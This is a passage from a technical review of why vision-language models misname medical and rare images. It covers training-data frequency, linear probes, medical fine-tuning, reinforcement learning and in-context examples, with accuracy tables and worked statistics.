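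As with a squiggle, the model may never have learned which word goes with an unfamiliar sign on a scan. The naming experiments suggest that labelled medical images could teach it this link. Listing the possible names may not be enough. In Shi's tests, including the correct answer in a list of four roughly halved the gap for models that don't reason first. But models in the CVPR study still scored close to chance on lymph-node tissue, even though the prompts always listed the categories.

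Describing a disease's appearance in words may not help much either. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, and asked how many of each shape the code would draw. Versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral with vision training did no better than the text-only versions, though they did well when shown the drawing itself. If learning to use images doesn't improve how a model represents text, a prompt that describes an effusion as a whitish area may not help the model recognise one. The comparison is loose, because working out shapes from coordinates is much harder than understanding a short description.

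Having a model describe an image in writing before answering is also less promising for medical scans than for text. Transcribing the page first lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 8.3 points when the evidence in a document was purely pictorial. This fits GPT-5's results on difficult radiology cases, where longer reasoning barely helped.

Molecular drawings are easier to express as text, because a SMILES string can record the whole structure. A model could write the string first and then answer from it. But general models still misread most complex patent drawings, and any misread bond would carry over into the answer. This would not help much with the CVPR study's molecular datasets either, since their questions are about activity rather than structure.

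Expectations could matter more in medicine. GPT-5 tends to mistake rare lung malformations for common diseases, much as other models counted two legs on a three-legged chicken. The common diagnosis is usually right, so average accuracy on ordinary patients would hide this tendency. Researchers could adapt Vo and colleagues' test to medicine by showing models X-rays of people whose heart is on the right side of the chest and asking which side it is on.

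## How training exposure affects recognition

The CVPR study attributes mapping failure to a shortage of specialised training data. According to this explanation, a model can name something only if it was trained on enough images of that thing paired with its name. Researchers can test this more directly with everyday photographs than with medical images, because they can count how often a name appears in a model's training data, or remove it and retrain the model.

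### LLaVA as an image classifier

LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's encoder but is much worse than CLIP at classifying images. Yuhui Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), a different team from the CVPR study's, investigated the cause in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* They used ImageNet and three smaller collections: 102 kinds of flower, 196 types of car, and the 101 mostly everyday categories of Caltech101. The table shows accuracy in percent.

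| Measured on | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's written answers | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| LLaVA's ranking of the names | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 | 85.6 |
| Probe of LLaVA's last layer | 77.1 | 96.2 | 82.8 | 97.3 |
| LLaVA with its connector fine-tuned | 85.7 | 97.6 | 90.4 | 97.5 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 | 97.6 |

LLaVA gave its written answers without a list of categories to choose from. Rewording the question made little difference, with accuracy on ImageNet ranging from 19.7% to 22.8% across three versions. Accepting synonyms as correct added 1.8 points.

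For the second row, the researchers calculated how probable LLaVA found each category name and chose the best one. They also corrected for names that are probable whatever the picture shows:

$$\text{score} = t \cdot p(\text{name} \mid \text{image, question}) + (1 - t) \cdot p(\text{name} \mid \text{question})$$

Suppose *t* is 1.5. A name with a probability of 0.10 with the image and 0.08 without it scores 0.11. A name with a probability of 0.09 with the image and 0.01 without it scores 0.13 and is chosen, because the image raised its probability more. This method raised LLaVA's accuracy on cars from 0% to 48.8% without any training. Much of that failure therefore came from how LLaVA worded its answers. But its best ImageNet score, 47.6%, was almost 30 points below the probe's.

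On flowers, a probe scored 94.5% using only the vector at the last position of the prompt, where LLaVA begins its answer. The information was therefore available when LLaVA began to answer, yet only 5.9% of its written answers were correct. The probe that Chandhok and colleagues trained on the language model's output did far worse on dog breeds, but the two teams used different images and trained their probes separately.

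Fine-tuning the connector alone made LLaVA about as accurate as a classifier trained on CLIP's features. The flower collection has only about 2,000 training images, or 20 per kind, though LLaVA trained on each one 50 times. A few labelled examples can therefore be enough when the encoder already captures the differences between categories. The training examples don't have to be classification questions. When Yuhui Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on captions that mentioned the flower's name, it named 92.0% of the flowers correctly.

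Newer models do better without such training. GPT-4 scored 60.6% on ImageNet in 2024 when given the list of names, and GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on the original labels in later tests by Volkov and colleagues.

### Common and rare names

LLaVA's training data are public, so researchers could count how often each ImageNet category name appears in the text. LLaVA correctly identified 82.7% of images in categories named more than 10,000 times, and 3.0% of images in categories named fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

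A correlation cannot show that rarity caused the errors. Names that are common in LLaVA's training data are probably also common in the text its language model was trained on earlier. Rare names also tend to be more specific, and the scoring counts "dog" as wrong for a picture of a rare breed. Objects with common names might also be easier to recognise.

The team's results for CLIP address only this last possibility. CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of −0.13 with the same counts, so the common categories were not easier for the encoder. After LLaVA was fine-tuned on ImageNet, where the categories have similar numbers of images, the correlation between its accuracy and the counts fell to −0.02. This is stronger evidence because the fine-tuning changed how often LLaVA saw each category, but it also taught LLaVA to answer with a specific name.

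*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL. Their accuracy on an emotion correlated with how often its name appears in books. Word counts from books are only a rough substitute for the models' training data, so this is weaker evidence that training exposure affects accuracy.

### How much data a concept needs

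CLIP's accuracy does seem to depend on how often a concept appears in CLIP's own training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and searched public training collections for them. They counted an image–caption pair only if the caption contained the concept and an image-tagging model also detected it in the picture. Across CLIP models trained on four collections, average accuracy roughly followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

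$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{number of pairs})$$

If each tenfold increase in image-text pairs added 10 percentage points, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as many pairs. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in every collection, so combining them would help less than their total size suggests.

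The trend persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions, so near-copies of the test images don't explain it. But some of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, look much like other snakes and birds, and might be difficult to recognise even with plenty of examples.

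*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) tested the effect of concept frequency directly by repeating rare concepts more often while training a CLIP-style model. The model did better on rare concepts than one trained in the usual way on twice as many samples, and lost almost no performance on common ones. Some common categories still had low accuracy, so frequency was not the only influence.

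Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. The gap was narrower for stronger models. Among the larger ones, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. Some concepts are still hard for recent models. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tested 37 vision-language models, and none recognised as many as 80% of the target concepts on the first level of its test or 60% on the second.

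Larger training sets may not help models learn what captions leave out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that "black" appears in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, while only about 0.2% of the data is useful for learning the order of events. Those examples also have little in common, since a picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam. The caption of a medical image may likewise give the diagnosis without describing the sign that supports it.

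### Removing a concept from the training data

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a mapping failure. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5, each without image–text pairs for five of 15 concepts, such as zebras, pizzas and umbrellas. The vision encoder had trained as an ImageNet classifier, so it could already recognise all 15, but it had never trained on captions. The language model could describe the concepts in text.

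LLaVA named the concept in 87.3% of test images when trained on the full data, but in 21.5% when trained without the relevant pairs. Without those pairs, it described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". Since the encoder and the language model started out the same both times, the missing pairs must have caused most of the difference.

The 21.5% figure may be too high, because some pairs probably escaped the filter. In an early run, about 20 captions that spelled "toothbrush" as two words remained in the data, and LLaVA detected toothbrushes much more often as a result. This fits the flower experiment, where about 20 images per kind were enough.

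The researchers explain the failure with some linear algebra. Suppose the connector multiplies each visual vector *v* by a matrix *T* and has learned to map horses and stripes to the language model's vectors *w* for those words. If the encoder represents a zebra as a horse plus stripes, then:

$$T v_{\text{zebra}} = T v_{\text{horse}} + T v_{\text{stripes}} = w_{\text{horse}} + w_{\text{stripes}}$$

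A vision model may represent a zebra as the sum of a horse and stripes, but this leads to the right word only if the language model represents "zebra" the same way. One study tested whether such relationships carry over, using analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models placed the correct answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%.

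Gideoni and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist however large models become. Many of the analogies involve countries and capital cities, which photographs can hardly represent. Their small captioning models also named only 1.2% of the missing concepts, compared with 21.5% for LLaVA, so size may help. The models trained on the full data learned the concepts from direct examples, so a mismatch doesn't prevent a connector from doing so.

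### Concepts that are new to the encoder

The encoder in the zebra experiment had already learned what zebras look like. With medical images, a model may have to learn the visual pattern as well as its name. Boppana, Yun and colleagues at Brown University studied this in *Multimodal Concept Mapping*, using drawings of shapes that vary in size, colour and form, such as a small black square.

In one experiment, researchers trained vision encoders from scratch on images of shapes, withholding up to eight of 15 properties, such as "orange" or "triangle". They then joined each encoder to a language model and trained the combination on captioned images of every shape. Accuracy was much lower on shapes with properties the encoder had not seen in the first stage, and fell further as the number of these properties increased. The models also had trouble with familiar properties in new combinations,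 such as a black triangle when the only black shapes the encoder had seen were squares.

These results suggest that adding captioned images late in training may not make up for an encoder's lack of exposure to a property. But the new properties were also at a disadvantage because their names were meaningless three-character strings and their images came with only one type of caption, while familiar shapes came with seven types of question. A fair comparison would use invented names and the same types of question for both.

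### Why more medical data helped so little

If exposure matters, models trained on large medical collections should beat the general models they came from. Zhu and colleagues compared five of these medical models with their base models after fine-tuning both groups on the target task. The table shows the change in average accuracy across breast ultrasound, chest CT and chest X-rays.

| Medical model | Base model | Change (points) |
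|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.37 |
| Lingshu-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.27 |
| ShizhenGPT-7B-VL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.59 |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | −1.66 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | +1.17 |

All five differences could be due to chance. The accuracies are consistent with test sets of 150 ultrasound images, 203 CT images and 624 X-rays. If two equally good models make independent errors, the difference between their average accuracies has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Medical training could therefore raise or lower average accuracy by a few points, or have no effect, but a large benefit is unlikely.

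One possible reason is that much of the medical training data had little to do with these tasks. The first MedGemma's encoder trained on about 33 million medical image–text pairs, but 32.5 million showed patches of tissue under a microscope. Only about 231,000 were chest X-rays from its main X-ray collection, and Zhu and colleagues list no ultrasound collection. ShizhenGPT, which specialises in traditional Chinese medicine, trained partly on pulse recordings and data on smells.

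Fine-tuning may also have hidden the benefit of medical training. If medical training mainly teaches a model which words go with which images, a general model can learn the same thing during fine-tuning from the target task's labelled examples. Researchers have to test the models before fine-tuning to see what medical training contributes by itself.

In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) used small versions of standard medical datasets to compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B with OctoMed, a version of it fine-tuned on a large medical collection. The models chose from a list of all the categories. The researchers also trained linear probes on both models' encoders. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 12 tasks.

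| Task | Chance | Qwen, probe | OctoMed, probe | Qwen, answers | OctoMed, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 50.0 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 50.5 | 86.0 |
| Types of blood cell | 12.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 13.2 | 76.0 |
| Types of bowel tissue | 11.1 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 26.5 | 64.5 |
| Organs on CT | 9.1 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 14.4 | 18.7 |
| Types of kidney cell | 12.5 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 10.4 | 12.7 |

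Blood cells are the clearest medical example of training repairing a mapping failure. Medical training raised the accuracy of the answers from chance to 76.0%, while the probe's accuracy was the same for both encoders. The features also distinguished organs on CT well, but medical training barely improved the answers, apparently because it was too general to teach the model to name the organs in these images. For kidney cells, even the probe was right only about half the time, so weak features are part of the problem.

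OctoMed may have trained on some of the same images, in which case its gains reflect direct exposure to these datasets. The gains would still support the idea that exposure matters, but they would be weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar images.

The pneumonia result also raises doubts about an earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues. On the same collection of children's X-rays, their probe scored only 74.5% on the encoder of ShizhenGPT, another model based on Qwen2.5-VL. The encoders and the resolution differ, but a gap of 18 points suggests that their probes may have missed information in the features. If so, the encoder contributes less to errors on these X-rays than their results imply.

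### From one hospital or scan type to another

Developers increasingly follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and is trained to favour those that score well. Jeddi and colleagues trained models this way on one type of image at a time and tested them on others. Training on one CT view of organs often improved accuracy on other views of the same organs. It helped less with pneumonia on X-rays and made little difference on microscope images or eye scans.

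They explain this with Pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 answers is correct. In their account, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on questions it already answers correctly some of the time, but adds little on questions it almost never gets right. They attribute new correct answers to fine-tuning on labelled examples.

The account is plausible, but a high Pass@16 is weak evidence that a model has any relevant knowledge. With *C* options and *K* independent random guesses, the probability of at least one correct answer is:

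$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^K$$

With 16 random guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 88% when there are eight types of blood cell to choose from, and over 99.99% for a yes/no question. A model could therefore do well on this measure by varying its answers at random.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse on images from another hospital. For *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned MedGemma 4B on 2,000 chest X-rays with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 more. All the X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, which MedGemma's encoder had already been trained on. One version of the reward was the number of findings the model and the reference labels shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. For example, if the labels are "effusion" and "pneumonia" and the model answers "effusion" and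 "oedema", the reward is 1/3.

Fine-tuning improved the model's score on X-rays from the NIH. Reinforcement learning then lowered that score by 19%, while raising the score on X-rays from Stanford by 23%. Berger and colleagues infer that the model learned signs that hold across hospitals during fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning then made it too specific to the benchmark.

Neither test set came from the hospital that supplied the training images, so a difference between hospitals cannot be the whole explanation. The training labels followed the same scheme as Stanford's, while the NIH labels came from different software. The model may therefore have learned how one project labels X-rays, such as when to report a lung lesion, rather than how one hospital's X-rays look. Radiologists could help separate these explanations by relabelling both test sets under the same rules.

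Supervised training can carry over well to sources the model wasn't trained on. In *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a collection of medical videos scored 61.6% on multiple-choice questions about videos from a source that supplied no training data, compared with 18.2% for an earlier medical model. After further training, the 4-billion-parameter model also beat the commercial models tested, including GPT-6 Luna, on every measure reported for the unseen hospitals. The two medical models differ in more than their training data, so their scores don't show how much of the gap comes from that data.

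### What a model can lose

Training a model to name objects can make it worse at other tasks. Yuhui Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions that require a model to identify an object and know something about it, such as where an animal comes from. LLaVA's score fell from 38.0% to 30.6% after fine-tuning on ImageNet alone, although it had become far better at naming the objects.

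Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The term may overstate what happened here, because the new training covered only one kind of reply, the name of an object. The model may have kept the relevant facts but stopped using them to answer other kinds of question.

Mixing the ImageNet examples with LLaVA's original training data prevented the loss. The model then scored 84.4% on ImageNet and 49.8% on the new questions, and its results on three general benchmarks hardly changed. Before this training, LLaVA answered only 55.9% of the questions correctly even when it was given the object's correct name, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty came from missing knowledge rather than failed recognition.

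Medical training can cause similar losses. In tests by Jeddi and colleagues, QoQ-Med, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, did better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on breast ultrasound but worse on skin lesions (27.5% against 33.5%) and eye scans (28.7% against 32.6%). MedGemma's developers mixed general images and text with the medical data during part of its training, the same precaution that worked for LLaVA.

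## Learning from examples in the prompt

If a model already captures the visual signs of a disease but doesn't connect them to the disease's name, a few labelled images in the prompt might supply the connection without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and performance improved. They interpreted the improvement as support for mapping failure, the idea that the models' errors come from this missing connection.

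### From no examples to eight

The researchers first simplified the tasks. The test images came in equal numbers from each category, and the model seems to have chosen between only two categories per question, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. For example, one skin lesion question in the study's 2024 version offers "melanocytic nevi" and "benign keratosis-like lesions" instead of all seven names.

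The prompt contained 0, 2, 4 or 8 examples from the same distribution as the test images, with both categories equally likely. Each example had an image, the question, the options and the correct answer. The table shows accuracy by number of examples.

| Dataset | GPT-4, 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Gemini 1.5, 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOVFour | 0.453 | 0.688 | 0.831 | 0.843 | 0.742 | 0.870 | 0.842 | 0.798 |
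| iWildCam | 0.642 | 0.728 | 0.890 | 0.927 | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| NIH-Chest | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.720 | 0.736 | 0.585 | 0.626 | 0.663 | 0.693 |
| CT-XCOV | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.658 | 0.591 | 0.543 | 0.571 | 0.615 | 0.813 |
| HAM10000 | 0.544 | 0.645 | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.533 | 0.708 | 0.656 | 0.756 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.452 | 0.532 | 0.505 | 0.585 | 0.504 |
| DrugOOD, protein | 0.463 | 0.449 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.480 | 0.532 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
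| DrugOOD, size | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.292 | 0.355 | 0.452 | 0.408 | 0.455 | 0.501 |
| DrugOOD, assay | 0.447 | 0.454 | 0.500 | 0.395 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.438 | 0.465 |

With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on XCOVFour's chest X-rays rose from 0.453 to 0.843, and Gemini's on skin lesions rose from 0.533 to 0.756. Neither model improved steadily on Camelyon17's lymph-node tissue or on the drawings of molecules, which don't show the molecules' activity. Adding examples sometimes lowered accuracy. Gemini did best on XCOVFour with two examples, and its accuracy was 7 points lower with eight.

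The first column for each model shows its scores without examples, which are not comparable with those in the study's main test. GPT-4's score on NIH-Chest was far above its 0.098 in the main test, and Gemini's score on XCOVFour was 0.742, compared with 0.390. On CT-XCOV and Camelyon17, which had two categories in both tests, the scores differed by less than 5 points.

### Which gains are larger than chance

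The study's main text doesn't give the number of test images, but some scores hint at it. In the experiment on spurious correlations, 17 of GPT-4's 20 scores are whole hundredths, such as 0.530. Only about two would be if the third decimal were random, so each test probably had about 100 images. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images is:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

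An accuracy of 50% measured on 100 images has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 7 points, so it has to reach roughly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold is lower if both tests used the same images and most answers stayed the same.

If the tests in the table were about that size, four of the gains from zero to eight examples are unlikely to be luck: GPT-4's on XCOVFour and iWildCam, and Gemini's on CT-XCOV and HAM10000. Older versions of the two models also gained 18 to 47 points in these four cases in the 2024 version, which makes the gains more credible. On NIH-Chest, each model gained only about 10 points. Either gain could be luck, though it is less likely that both are.

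This formula leaves out the error that comes from the choice of examples. With eight balanced examples on CT-XCOV, the older GPT-4V scored 0.438 in one of the 2024 tables and 0.540 in another, although the two conditions look identical.

### What else an example teaches

The gains alone don't show a mapping failure, because connecting a visual pattern with a word is only one of several things a labelled example does.

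Examples in the prompt can show what the labels mean. The categories in CT-XCOV are "positive" and "negative", but the study's standard prompt is only a question about what is in the image, with no mention of COVID-19. In one case, Gemini interpreted a scan from the negative category as showing lung cancer and wrongly answered "positive". That answer would be reasonable if the question were about disease in general. A few examples might clear this up, but so might a sentence explaining the labels. The longer prompt, which explained the categories, raised the older Gemini's accuracy on these scans by 20 points without any examples, while eight examples raised it by 28. Much of the gain from examples on CT-XCOV could therefore come from correcting a misunderstanding of the labels.

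This explanation fits iWildCam less well, because that dataset uses scientific names. In one reply to a prompt without examples, Gemini gave "impala" as the common name for *Aepyceros melampus*, so it could already interpret at least that name.

Examples also show the model what form its answer should take, which could help if it tends to hedge or refuse. But they can also have the opposite effect. On the DrugOOD assay split, GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 0.447 to 0.139 with two examples in the prompt. If half of its usable answers were right, only about 28% of all its answers were usable.

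In-context examples are a rough substitute for the probes that outsiders can't train on GPT-4 or Gemini. GPT-4 could not have reached 0.843 on XCOVFour unless its visual features differed between the two categories. The examples and test images came from the same collection, however, so the difference might be something other than disease, such as marks left by different X-ray machines. The gains from adding examples are therefore evidence against weak features on that dataset, but they don't show whether the problem was a mapping failure or a misreading.

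### When the examples have the wrong proportions

A model may also learn from the examples how common each category is. To test this, Zhang and colleagues kept the test images balanced and changed the mix of the eight examples from 4:4 to 6:2 or 7:1, with either category in the majority. The scores in this experiment and the one on spurious correlations are identical to those in the 2024 version, so they come from GPT-4V and the older Gemini.

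Suppose a scan looks three times as likely to come from a patient without COVID-19 as from one with it. If the two groups are equally common, the probability of COVID-19 is 25%. A model that treats a 7:1 mix as the true proportions would calculate:

$$\text{odds of COVID-19} = \frac{7}{1} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{7}{3}$$

That is a probability of 70%, so the answer changes although the scan is the same. GPT-4V's answer to one positive scan also changed with the examples. It answered "negative" when the ratio of examples was 1:7 and "positive" when it was 4:4. At 7:1 it answered "positive" with a confidence of 0.99, but its explanation described a tumour.

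Accuracy was lower with unbalanced examples than with balanced ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Gemini's score on XCOVFour, for example, dropped from 0.828 to 0.699 at both 7:1 and 6:2. The 22 drops are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because each group of four comparisons uses the same balanced score, and if that score was high by chance, all four would look like drops. On CT-XCOV, GPT-4V's drops of 4 to 10 points are no larger than the unexplained difference between its two balanced scores. On XCOVFour, GPT-4V did slightly better at 6:2 and 7:1 than with balanced examples.

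*What Makes Multimodal In Context Learning Work* (2024) cites earlier studies that found a similar bias towards the majority label, a bias towards the most recent example, and sensitivity to the order of the examples.

### When the background predicts the label

To test the effect of spurious correlations, Zhang and colleagues used two categories from two domains, such as two camera locations. In the examples, impalas came only from the first location and zebras only from the second, and the test images reversed this. Without examples, Gemini recognised a Grevy's zebra and described its stripes. With two, four or eight examples, it identified the same animal as an impala, and twice it mentioned horns.

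| Dataset | GPT-4V, 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Gemini, 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.896 | 0.490 | 0.784 | 0.803 | 0.469 | 0.641 | 0.563 | 0.583 |
| DomainNet | 0.850 | 0.730 | 0.930 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.940 | 0.860 |
| iWildCam | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.929 | 0.786 | 0.854 | 0.936 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.500 | 0.530 | 0.550 | 0.470 | 0.510 | 0.520 | 0.521 | 0.541 |
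| HAM10000 | 0.490 | 0.530 | 0.520 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.626 | 0.643 | 0.646 |

A model that always answered according to the domain would score 0 on these test images. With two examples, GPT-4V's score on coloured digits fell from 0.896 to 0.490. It would get that score if it answered according to the domain on about 45% of the images and did as well as before on the rest. It recovered most of the loss with more examples, and on DomainNet it ended up 12 points above its starting score. Gemini improved on the coloured digits despite the misleading examples.

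The experiment has no control that pairs the same test images with the same number of harmless examples, so a drop in accuracy may have other causes. Comparison with the first experiment suggests that misleading examples do harm in a different way, by removing most of the benefit that examples usually bring. Eight matching examples raised GPT-4V's accuracy on skin lesions from 0.539 to 0.742, while eight misleading ones raised it only from 0.490 to 0.510. Gemini gained 18 points with matching examples and 6 with misleading ones. The two experiments used different test images, but both models show the same pattern.

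### When the examples come from another domain

The study contradicts itself about domain shift. Its abstract lists domain shifts among the weaknesses of in-context learning, but its list of contributions says that they do not significantly hinder generalisation. The results support the second claim. GPT-4V gained 28.8 points on iWildCam with eight examples from another domain, compared with 36.6 with examples from the same domain. On HAM10000, it gained 13.9 points instead of 20.3, while Gemini gained 18.2 points with either set of examples. With about 100 images per test, differences of 6 to 8 points could be due to chance, but it remains possible that domain shift modestly reduces the gain.

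Some of these shifts may also have been mild. The HAM10000 domains named in the 2024 version include "Histopathology" (examining tissue), "Consensus" (expert agreement) and "Confocal" (using a special microscope), which are ways doctors confirmed a diagnosis. Lesions that doctors chose to biopsy may look more suspicious than others, but this is a smaller change than a new hospital or camera. The HAM10000 result is therefore weak evidence of how well models handle images from a new clinic.

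Other researchers have tried to choose better examples for a new setting. *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts* (2024) compares methods of retrieving them. In *From Small to Large*, Zhou (2025) recommends examples whose relevant features stay the same across domains.

### Hundreds of examples

Eight examples may be too few to teach a difficult distinction. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 examples. They kept the original categories and balanced the test sets. The table shows percentage accuracy with no labelled examples and with the number of examples that worked best.

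| Dataset | Categories | Test images | GPT-4o, none | GPT-4o, best | Gemini, none | Gemini, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 7 | 210 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 33.3 | 56.5 |
| FIVES (eye disease) | 4 | 120 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 100 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| TerraInc | 9 | 270 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 66.7 |
| DrugOOD, assay | 2 | 200 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 55.5 |

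On skin lesions, the gains of 19 and 23 points are far beyond sampling error. The molecules again show almost no gain. With 200 images, a gain has a standard error of about 5 points, and picking the best of several scores inflates the gain further.

The "best" column can flatter a model whose results are erratic. Jiang and colleagues also fitted a line through each model's score without examples:

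$$\text{accuracy} \approx \text{accuracy with none} + b \log_{10}(N + 1)$$

*N* is the number of examples and *b* is roughly the gain for each tenfold increase. For Gemini on HAM10000, *b* is 6.9 points, so 805 examples should add about 20 points, close to the best result. For GPT-4o on Camelyon17, *b* is only 1.0, so a thousand examples should add 3 points, although the best score was 13 points higher. GPT-4o's accuracy often fell sharply with the first few examples before it recovered, so a test that stops at eight could miss a later gain.

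Both models started well above chance on Camelyon17, at 77% and 71%, whereas GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 scored below 50% in the CVPR study. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues put several test images into each request, so a model could compare tissue patches with one another even without labels.

Gemini classified images more accurately when the prompt also included 49 unlabelled images from all the categories. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points on TerraInc's camera-trap pictures and 4.5 points on UCMerced's satellite images. Adding Gemini's own earlier guesses as labels raised it by a further 5.5 and 2.7 points. None of these labels came from outside the model, so examples can improve accuracy without adding information about which name goes with which image. Seeing the range of images may help a model judge what is unusual about one of them.

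Two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, didn't benefit from examples. Gemini did, but classifying one skin lesion with 350 examples cost 84 cents, compared with 0.4 cents without any. Sending 50 test images per request cut the price to about 9 cents per image.

### Better recognition or fewer false alarms

GPT-4V failed on lymph nodes in the CVPR study, but not in every test. In *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024) tested it on PatchCamelyon, a related set of lymph-node patches, and on MHIST, which has two types of bowel polyp. For each test image, they used Phikon, an encoder trained on pathology images, to find the most similar examples from each category. With ten examples per category, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 88.3% on lymph nodes and from 56.7% to 83.3% on polyps.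 Each test had only 60 images, so the 95% confidence interval for the 88.3% accuracy is wide, from 80% to 95%.

The errors reveal more than the averages do. Without examples, GPT-4V found all 30 lymph-node patches with tumour but also reported tumour in 24 of the 30 normal ones. With ten examples per category, it found 29 of the tumours and recognised 24 normal patches. It may have learned to see tumours better, or it may only have become less ready to report one. A standard measure of how well a reader separates two categories, whatever its threshold, is:

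$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of tumours found}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of normal patches recognised})$$

With examples, GPT-4V's *d′*, which measures how well it separates tumour patches from normal ones, was about 2.7. With the same *d′* but a threshold for reporting a tumour so low that it recognised only 20% of normal patches, it would find 99.98% of tumours. Without examples, it found 30 out of 30, which is consistent with that prediction. A change of threshold could therefore explain the entire improvement, although the data don't rule out better recognition.

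A change of threshold can't explain why GPT-4V's accuracy on the polyps rose to 83.3% when the prompt included examples. Without examples, the model identified 83% of one type and 30% of the other, so *d′* was about 0.4, and even the best threshold would have given an accuracy of only 59%. The rise is better evidence that the examples taught the model a visual distinction, or let it match each polyp to the examples most like it. The polyps were relatively easy to classify, because Ferber and colleagues kept only those on which all seven pathologists agreed.

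Ferber and colleagues trained four small image classifiers on the same example images that GPT-4V received. GPT-4V scored slightly higher than the best classifier on lymph nodes (88.3% against 81.7%) and polyps (83.3% against 80.0%), but the confidence intervals overlap widely. With five examples of each of eight types of bowel tissue, GPT-4V improved from 32.5% to 77.5%, while the best classifier reached 96.7%. The 40 images therefore contained much more usable information than GPT-4V drew from them.

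All of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may need fewer examples or make better use of them.

### Letting attention heads vote

A model can do badly with examples in its prompt even when its internal vectors separate the categories well. Mitra, Huang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, a paper from the 2025 ICCV conference, classify images directly from those vectors. They use attention heads, the units in each layer that move information from one position in the sequence to another. The model's parameters don't change, and the method has three steps:

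1. Run about 20 labelled examples per category through the model, one at a time, and record each head's output at the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins.
2. Average each head's outputs for each category. Check how often each example's output is closest to the average for its own category, and keep the 20 heads that do best, under 5% of the total.
3. For a new image, let each of the 20 heads vote for the category with the nearest average, and choose the category with the most votes.

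If *h* is a head's output for the new image and *μ*_c is its average for category *c*, the head's vote is:

$$\text{vote} = \arg\max_c \ \text{sim}(h, \mu_c)$$

The next table shows percent accuracy on questions with four options. EuroSAT has satellite images of land use, and the LoRA column shows fine-tuning results.

| Model and dataset | Written answer | With four examples in the prompt | LoRA | Vote of 20 heads |
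|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, EuroSAT | 66.5 | 47.1 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
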